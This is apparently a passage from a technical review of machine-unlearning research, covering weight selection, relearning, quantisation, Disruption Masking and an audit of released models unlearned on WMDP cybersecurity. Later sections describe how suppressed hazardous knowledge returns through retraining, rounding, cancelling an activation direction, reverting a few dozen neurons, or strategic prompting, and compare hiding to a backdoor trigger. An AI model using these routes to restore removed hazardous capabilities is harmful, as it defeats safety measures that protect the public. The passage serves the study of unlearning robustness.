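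The selections for NPO and SimNPO scored about 0.143 on the overlap measure that Habbati and colleagues applied to masks, which means that they shared a quarter of their vectors. Chance would produce about 1% or less, so the two objectives lead to many of the same choices, although most of the selected vectors differ.

The disagreement arises partly because the two objectives give the forget-set answers different weights. At the first step, NPO gives every answer a weight of 1. SimNPO's weight, as Fan and colleagues derive it, is

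$$\frac{2\,\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1 + \bar p^{\,\beta}} \cdot \frac{1}{|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If two answers both have $\bar p = 0.9$ but one has 10 tokens and the other 40, SimNPO gives the short one four times the weight. Value vectors that matter to short answers therefore rise in the ranking. Sampling noise may also contribute. Qian and colleagues do not report how far two selections for the same objective would overlap if they came from different batches.

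The objective also changed how well other selection methods performed. On LACUNA, a causal score called Projected Causal ranked first of ten methods with NPO and eighth with SimNPO. A Fisher ratio based on Cha and colleagues' work moved from eighth with NPO to second with SimNPO.

### Revising the selection late in training

A selection can also go out of date as the model changes. *Navigating by Old Maps* tracked which components of two language models mattered to a task during ordinary fine-tuning. The importance of attention components shifted much more than that of feed-forward ones. On arithmetic, training 800 components chosen at the start worked about as well as training 800 random ones, while choosing them by their importance after a complete trial run worked better. When the task was to unlearn hazardous biology, which depends more on feed-forward components, the initial choice beat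 a random one by about two percentage points on both forgetting and retention. Intervention Score selects only feed-forward vectors in these experiments, so revising the selection may help little.

Qian and colleagues reconsider the selection once. On Natural-TOFU, they pause at step 160 of 200 and save the complete state of the run. From that state, they train for 20 steps twice, once with the original selection and once with 1% of it replaced. To make the replacement, they drop the lowest-ranked vectors in the selection and add the highest-ranked ones outside it. If the replacement raises the net score by more than a threshold set on separate runs, they complete the training five times, replacing 0%, 1%, 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the selection, and keep the best result. Otherwise they continue with the original selection.

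They call the procedure "dynamic intervention re-ranking", but the replacements follow the ranking from before training. A vector that becomes important later can enter the selection only if it was already close to the cut-off.

A run that ends its search after the short test uses 1.1 times as much compute as ordinary unlearning, and a run that tries all five endings uses 1.8 times as much. For gradient difference on LACUNA, half the runs went on to the five endings, so the average was 1.45 times. Qian and colleagues compare this with trying every option at five points in training, which uses 16 times as much. A more natural alternative is to skip the short test and always try the five endings, which uses 1.8 times as much, so the short test saves about a fifth of the compute.

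The revision cannot lower the reported net score, because it uses that same score to choose among five options, including the original selection. Replacing vectors at random would probably also raise the score somewhat, since it too would provide several options to choose from. The experiments do not include this control.

### Results on TOFU and LACUNA

On Natural-TOFU, Intervention Score with late revision beat ten other selection methods in 19 of 20 comparisons, but several margins were close to zero. The table shows its lead in net score over six of those methods, averaged over Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

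| Competing selection | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRAIL | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Fisher ratio | 0.003 | −0.001 |
| Random | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Activation patching | 0.030 | 0.098 |
| MemFlex | 0.095 | 0.210 |
| WAGLE | 0.136 | 0.298 |

A random selection did nearly as well as Intervention Score and better than seven of the other nine methods, including WAGLE and MemFlex. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' results on TOFU. Each margin is also the sum of figures from two sets of runs, one for the initial selection and one for the late revision. Without the revision, the lead over random was only 0.003 with NPO and 0.002 with SimNPO.

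Selection mattered more on LACUNA's 7B model. Averaged over NPO and SimNPO, the net score was 4.19 for a fixed selection by Intervention Score, 4.06 for MemFlex, 3.86 for WAGLE and 3.07 for a random selection. Intervention Score's lead over MemFlex was within the margin of uncertainty.

The advantage over random selection is unlikely to come from locating the planted records, because LACUNA scatters them almost evenly across the value vectors outside the last two layers. The scoring may instead select influential vectors, and training these produces faster forgetting under the same training settings, which these experiments used for every selection. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting the learning rate for each selection.

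Qian and colleagues also compared the full method, with late revision, against three competing selections for each objective. It scored 0.43 to 0.85 higher with NPO and 0.50 to 0.57 higher with SimNPO. In separate runs, the revision added only 0.002 and 0.008, so the initial selection probably accounts for almost all of the lead. Scores varied a lot between sets of runs. With NPO, Projected Causal averaged 5.76 in this comparison, below Intervention Score's 6.19, but 6.54 in the earlier comparison of ten methods.

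With gradient difference, five of the eight competing fixed selections did better than Intervention Score, even with its late revision. Projected Causal averaged 109.7 and Intervention Score 102.6. Most of this gap came from birth cities, where all eight competitors did better than Intervention Score. Without birth cities, Intervention Score led Projected Causal by 0.014 on average but lost five of the nine runs. When Qian and colleagues repeated the three remaining kinds of detail with new random seeds, Projected Causal led by 0.86. The gradient-difference comparison did not include a random selection.

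Late revision raised the average score with gradient difference by 0.165, but the median gain was 0.0025 because six of the 12 runs kept their original selection and gained nothing. The six runs that changed their selection had a median gain of 0.365, which is small compared with scores of around 100. With the new seeds, only two of nine runs changed their selection, and the average gain was 0.01.

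### No relearning test

Qian and colleagues did not run a relearning test in these experiments, and they leave stronger attacks on the edited models to future work. Their results therefore cover only forgetting and collateral damage immediately after the edit. In the planted-fact experiment, training the adapter leaves the model's own weights unchanged, so a fact stored in those weights would return if someone detached the adapter. On LACUNA, the gradient-difference edits could change about 457 million of the model's seven billion weights, and more than 90% of the weights that held the planted records stayed frozen.

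## Whether removed knowledge comes back: relearning, weight distance and an audit of unlearned models

Further training can bring back knowledge that an unlearned model seemed to have lost. Guo and colleagues' edits to the lookup layers and LACUNA's oracle mask both held up fairly well under such relearning, although they left most of the model frozen. Sparse edits might still be especially vulnerable, because changing few weights keeps the model close to the original, and a small correction could return it there.

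### How far a sparse edit moves the weights

The usual measure of distance between the original weights $\theta_o$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ is

$$\lVert \theta_u - \theta_o \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_{u,i} - \theta_{o,i})^2}$$

If an edit moves $k$ weights by $\delta$ each, the distance is $\delta\sqrt{k}$. Moving all 11 million weights of ResNet18 by 0.01 gives a distance of 33, and moving 1% of them by 0.01 gives 3.3. The sparse edit could cover the same distance as the full one by moving each of its weights ten times as far. Zeroing a random fifth of a network's weights is a large move of this kind, with a distance of about $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 45%, of the length of the whole weight vector. Halving every weight gives 50%.

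A rough calculation suggests why nearness could matter. Suppose the original weights minimise the retain loss, whose matrix of second derivatives is $H$, and unlearning adds a small change $\Delta$. Each step of ordinary training on the retain set then replaces $\Delta$ with $(I - \eta H)\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the share of the edit that survives $t$ steps is

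$$(1 - \eta h)^t$$

After 20 steps, 12% of the edit remains if $\eta h$ is 0.1, and 98% remains if it is 0.001. Training on the retain set therefore reverses the part of the edit that harmed retained knowledge. If that part was also blocking recall of the forget set, the forgotten knowledge returns too.

The length of $\Delta$ does not affect these percentages, but the calculation holds only near the original weights. A large edit may move the model past a ridge of high loss, and further training would then lead to a different region of weight space.

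### Recovery without the forget set

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied relearning mainly in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where they could feasibly train a reference model from scratch without the forget set. Each forget set had 500 images, either all aeroplanes or a mixture of classes. Typical and randomly chosen images were uninformative, because the reference model classified nearly all of them correctly without having seen them. The researchers therefore concentrated on atypical aeroplanes, because the reference model classified slightly under half of those correctly.

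Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on these images down to about 50%, close to the reference model's accuracy. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained each model a little further on the retain set alone. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% for random labelling, Circuit Breakers (which pushes internal activations away from their original values) and SCRUB (which pushes outputs on the forget set away from the original ones). The reference model stayed near 50%. The extra training included none of the forgotten images, so the unlearned models must have kept information about them.

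A simple membership inference attack had not detected this. It was right 51.6% of the time on the SCRUB model and 52.2% on the reference model, compared with 50% for guessing.

Two methods resisted relearning better. One fine-tunes on the retain set with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The other, Weight Distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. The table gives percentages for atypical aeroplanes before and after the further training.

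| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forget-set accuracy | Test accuracy afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight decay | 10 | 94.5 → 99.3 | 93.4 |
| Weight decay | 50 | 60.0 → 82.2 | 93.1 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8 → 66.1 | 92.8 |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5 → 61.1 | 90.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 10 | 52.8 → 61.4 | 89.9 |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8 → 58.6 | 89.6 |

Weight decay needed 100 epochs, a third as many as the original training. Noise worked after one epoch but lowered test accuracy by about three points. The methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy.

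They also tended to end up furthest from the original weights. The noise in Weight Distortion has a standard deviation of 0.02, so on 11 million weights it alone produces a distance of about 66. Random labelling, SCRUB and Circuit Breakers moved the model much less. Like Lee and colleagues, who worked with language models, Siddiqui and colleagues also mixed the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions. They found a barrier of high loss between the original model and the retrained one, but none between the original and SCRUB's model. A method designed to create a barrier without moving the weights far was less resistant to relearning than Weight Distortion, so they consider distance the better predictor of resistance.

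### What the experiment says about sparse edits

None of the methods that Siddiqui and colleagues describe kept most of the weights frozen throughout. They tested Selective Synaptic Dampening and a method that sets a random 20% of the weights to zero, but they followed both with fine-tuning on the retain set, which can change every weight. They did not test SalUn. They did test its usual objective, random labelling, without a mask, and it was among the most vulnerable methods. The experiment does not show whether a mask would have made it more or less vulnerable.

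In the paper's ranking by distance, Selective Synaptic Dampening comes just after the most vulnerable methods, and random zeroing is further up. Both start by changing a minority of the weights, so an edit's distance depends on how far each selected weight moves as well as how many are selected.

The distance unlearning moves a model's weights is an imperfect guide to whether the knowledge was removed. Swapping two hidden neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, can move the weights a long way without changing any of the model's answers. A short move can also erase knowledge completely. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, restoring the planted value vectors would have done this, while an edit of the same length to other vectors would only have suppressed the planted facts.

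Siddiqui and colleagues used distance most directly by adding a training term that rewards moving away from the original weights. With this term, ResNet18 resisted relearning well, but the resistance disappeared when they reused the settings on ResNet34, a network almost twice the size. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the model trained this way still recognised 84% of the forget set after unlearning, against 68% for the reference model. Further training on the retain set then lowered its score to 74%. Because the model had not forgotten enough to begin with, the absence of a later rise is weak evidence of erasure.

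### Rounding the weights

Developers often save memory by storing a model's weights at lower precision, which is called quantisation. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that quantisation can restore forgotten content in language models without further training. The proposed explanation is that unlearning changes each weight so little that the original and edited values round to the same number.

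Suppose each weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.05, so that 0.137 becomes 0.15. If unlearning had lowered that weight to 0.131, it would still round to 0.15 and the edit would be lost, whereas a weight lowered to 0.118 would round to 0.10. When the typical change is 5% of the spacing between allowed values, about 95% of the edited weights round to the same value they would have had without unlearning.

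Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to take larger steps and use a saliency score to restrict them to the parts of the model that matter most to the forget set. Larger steps make a change more likely to survive rounding but also do more damage, which the restriction is meant to contain. This reverses the argument about brittleness, because for a given total distance, an edit to fewer weights moves each one further, so a sparse edit should survive rounding better than one spread over the whole model.

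Rounding the weights did not bring back the forgotten images in Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers. Accuracy on the forget set did not change until the weights were rounded to about eight bits each, at which point the whole model failed. Further training brought the forgotten images back almost completely in the same classifiers, so passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that rounding is more likely to undo unlearning in language models because they have far more weights, so each weight needs to change less.

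### Updating only where the gradients agree

Unlearning can also try to avoid harming the retain set at every step, which leaves later training less to repair. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, do this with a rule they call Disruption Masking. Let $g_u$ be a weight's gradient for the unlearning objective and $g_r$ its gradient for the retain loss. The update uses

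$$g = g_u \cdot \mathbf{1}[\, g_u g_r > 0 \,]$$

The last factor is 1 when the two gradients have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Training moves each weight against its gradient, so when the signs agree, the same small step lowers both losses. The following example applies the rule to three weights.

| Weight | Unlearning gradient | Retain gradient | Gradient used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | +2.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
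| B | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| C | −1.0 | −0.3 | −1.0 |

Without the rule, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the retain loss by $-\eta(-1.0 + 0.05 + 0.3)$, a rise of $0.65\eta$. With the rule, weight A stays fixed and the retain loss falls by $0.35\eta$. The rule also slows forgetting, because it removes weight A's contribution of 4 of the 5.25 units by which the step would improve the unlearning objective, or about three quarters.

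A score based on gradient magnitudes would probably rank A first. A ratio might rank it lower, because its retain gradient is also the largest, but neither score would show that C's large retain gradient points in a helpful direction. Intervention Score uses signs, but it sums the effects over a whole group and fixes most of its selection in advance. Disruption Masking selects weights again at every step, comparing signs with a running average of recent retain gradients, which is less noisy than a single batch.

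Unlike a fixed mask, this rule limits the direction in which weights move more than the number that eventually move. If the signs were independent across weights and steps, half the weights would change at each step, and after ten steps only about one in a thousand would still have its original value.

The full method, MUDMAN, also trains a copy of the model on the forget set and takes the unlearning gradient from that copy. Sondej and colleagues suggest that ordinary unlearning makes knowledge dormant, after which gradients can no longer be used to find it, and that training the copy reactivates it. Finally, MUDMAN rescales the unlearning gradient to a constant length because the gradient otherwise shrinks late in training.

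### Results after relearning

Sondej and colleagues tried to remove Python programming and molecular biology knowledge from three language models with 14 million, 135 million and about a billion weights. For every method, they ran an automated search over hundreds of settings, judged each setting by the model's performance after a fixed amount of relearning, and rejected settings that damaged other abilities. In the biology test based on WMDP, they allowed general knowledge to fall by at most one percentage point. Without any unlearning, the model answered 43.5% of the hazardous biology questions correctly after the same further training.

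They report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR, an earlier method designed to resist relearning, by 40%. Disruption Masking accounted for most of the improvement. Removing the copy or the rescaling made results worse in most settings. They tested TAR without its usual first stage, which adds noise to the model's internal representations, so the full method might have done better.

The relearning data in these tests came from the forget set, so the models may have learned some of it anew. Sondej and colleagues recommend the stricter test that Deeb and Roger used in 2024, in which the questions cover only forgotten facts that were left out of the further training. In Deeb and Roger's experiment with existing methods, accuracy on those facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. A random mask that blocks the same share of updates at each step would be a control for the sign rule.

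The main MUDMAN experiments trained only the first matrix of each feed-forward block, or the gating matrix in models that have one. Sondej and colleagues found that training the second matrices, which contain the value vectors, or the attention matrices that compare tokens did a lot of damage for little gain. Their explanation is that only the first matrix can switch a neuron off. If neuron $i$ has activation $m_i = f(w_i \cdot x)$ and adds $m_i v_i$ to the block's output, the gradient for $v_i$ is proportional to $m_i$, and the gradient for $w_i$ is proportional to $f'(w_i \cdot x)$. When both gradients are zero, further training on the same text cannot switch the neuron back on. With smooth activation functions, both gradients are tiny instead of zero, so the neuron can recover, but slowly.

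If this is right, some of the earlier comparisons were unlikely to find durable forgetting because they selected value vectors. Lee and colleagues did this with both their oracle and random masks, and Qian and colleagues did it in their main selections.

### Neurons that hide knowledge

Two models can reach the same score on the forget set in different ways. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of an unwanted answer. Erasure reduces that contribution to zero. An edit could instead leave the neuron alone and make another contribute −3. The total is zero either way, but if later training halves the second neuron's contribution, the answer regains half its original score.

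In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in the three-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 after it had unlearned facts about celebrities. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. Neurons with positive scores support the answer, and those with negative scores oppose it. For most objectives, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, opposition grew more than support shrank. Under gradient difference, support fell mainly in the last layers, and the new opposing neurons were mostly in the attention matrices that determine which tokens attend to which.

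The score may exaggerate the growth in opposition because it depends on the model's confidence. Suppose the answer's probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the sum of the neurons' contributions. The gradient of $p$ is then proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.05 at $p = 0.95$ and 0.22 at $p = 0.33$. Lowering the model's confidence from 95% to 33% would make every neuron's score more than four times as large, even if no neuron's contribution to $z$ had changed. Yang and colleagues also found that support grew after gradient difference, as one would expect if the scale had changed.

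Yang and colleagues also tested whether unlearned models relearn the removed facts. They kept only the forget-set questions that each model got wrong, so accuracy started at zero, then trained the models either on a tenth of these facts or on unrelated instructions. The table shows percentage accuracy on the remaining facts for Llama and for a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. SSIUU, Yang and colleagues' own method, is gradient difference plus a penalty on changes in the opposing neurons' scores.

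| Method | Llama: some forgotten facts | Llama: unrelated text | Qwen: some forgotten facts | Qwen: unrelated text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 15.3 | 47.6 | 36.4 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 18.2 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 23.8 |
| KLUE | 57.1 | 28.3 | 33.3 | 22.7 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 13.0 |

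Each question had three options, so guessing would score 33%. The researchers had excluded every question the model answered correctly, so accuracy started at zero, and any training that shuffled the model's choices would raise it toward 33%. Most results after training on unrelated text are below 33% and are poor evidence that knowledge returned. Results near 50% or above are much harder to explain as guessing, and most of them followed training on some of the forgotten facts.

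On TOFU, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, training on unrelated text again restored very little. Scores afterwards were between 20 and 27, and randomly mismatched answers score about 20. Training on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised the existing methods' scores to between 44 and 88, compared with 90 before unlearning, and raised SSIUU's score to 32.

Of the methods in the table, KLUE is the most relevant to sparse edits because it updates only neurons that an attribution score links to the target knowledge. After training on some of the forgotten facts, models unlearned with KLUE recovered somewhat more than those unlearned with gradient difference in the two celebrity experiments, and slightly less on TOFU (43.7 against 45.4). In these tests, choosing neurons by their link to the target neither prevented recovery nor consistently increased it.

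SSIUU's results support the idea that limiting opposition makes forgetting more durable. Its advantage narrowed on Qwen when further training covered 30% of the forgotten facts, and accuracy on the rest reached 29%, still below chance. Yang and colleagues also read answers from the model's intermediate layers, offering the correct answer and one wrong alternative. After gradient difference, some late layers gave the correct answer only about 20% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%. A score this far below chance means the model still has information about the correct answer. With SSIUU, the figure was close to 50%.

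### The audit of public models

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, checked models that other groups had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP and then released. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compares each neuron with its counterpart before unlearning. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

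The counts come from a Chinese news report on the audit, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). On the usual test, in which a model picks A, B, C or D, some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The auditors also compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. By this measure, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

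This second measure can overstate what a model knows. Some correct answers may be easier to recognise from their wording, and the original model is more likely to have got questions with such answers right. The proper baseline would be a model that had never learned any cybersecurity.

Experiments on the models' internal activations are more convincing. In models unlearned with the methods K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the activations in a common direction. Cancelling that shift raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%, according to 新智元. A single direction shared by all the questions could hardly supply the answers to hundreds of them, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

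Shone and Dunlap compare one way of hiding knowledge to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Text about cybersecurity acts as the trigger and disrupts the model's computation. The methods that looked most successful on the multiple-choice test seem to work this way. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the correct answer instead appears partway through the network, but other answers overtake it near the output. These four methods strengthened some neurons that are active on all text, making them 3 to 50 times as strong, or hundreds of times as strong with TAR.

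None of these four requires a mask, and researchers usually train every weight with them. The figure of 14 out of 23 does not separate models with restricted updates from the rest, so it is only indirect evidence about sparse edits. It does show that unlearning can suppress knowledge without freezing most of the model. In several of the audited models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some correct answers rank first again. The effect depended on roughly 0.01% of the neurons, even though training could change any weight.

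Different questions can also expose suppressed knowledge without any change to the weights. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that models that had passed standard forgetting tests revealed the information they were meant to forget when researchers varied the questions and used strategic prompts.

### How many neurons hold a fact

The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), suggests how large an erasing edit might have to be. According to 新智元, making a model get a fact wrong meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of 18 facts. That is at most 0.06% of the model's neurons, so a small mask could in principle cover a fact. But a mask that covered only the few highest-scoring neurons would leave most of the neurons involved in the fact working.

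The same neurons also serve other facts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A score computed on cybersecurity questions might well select this neuron, and switching it off would weaken the biblical fact too. *Erase or Hide?* and the audit measure whether knowledge survives, but neither resolves the conflict between removing one fact and keeping another.

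*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that PISCES, a method that edits concepts directly in the weights, removed targets such as Harry Potter more robustly than competing methods and with less effect on other knowledge. When Shone and Dunlap disabled the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. A model that had never learned the fact might have made a similar guess.
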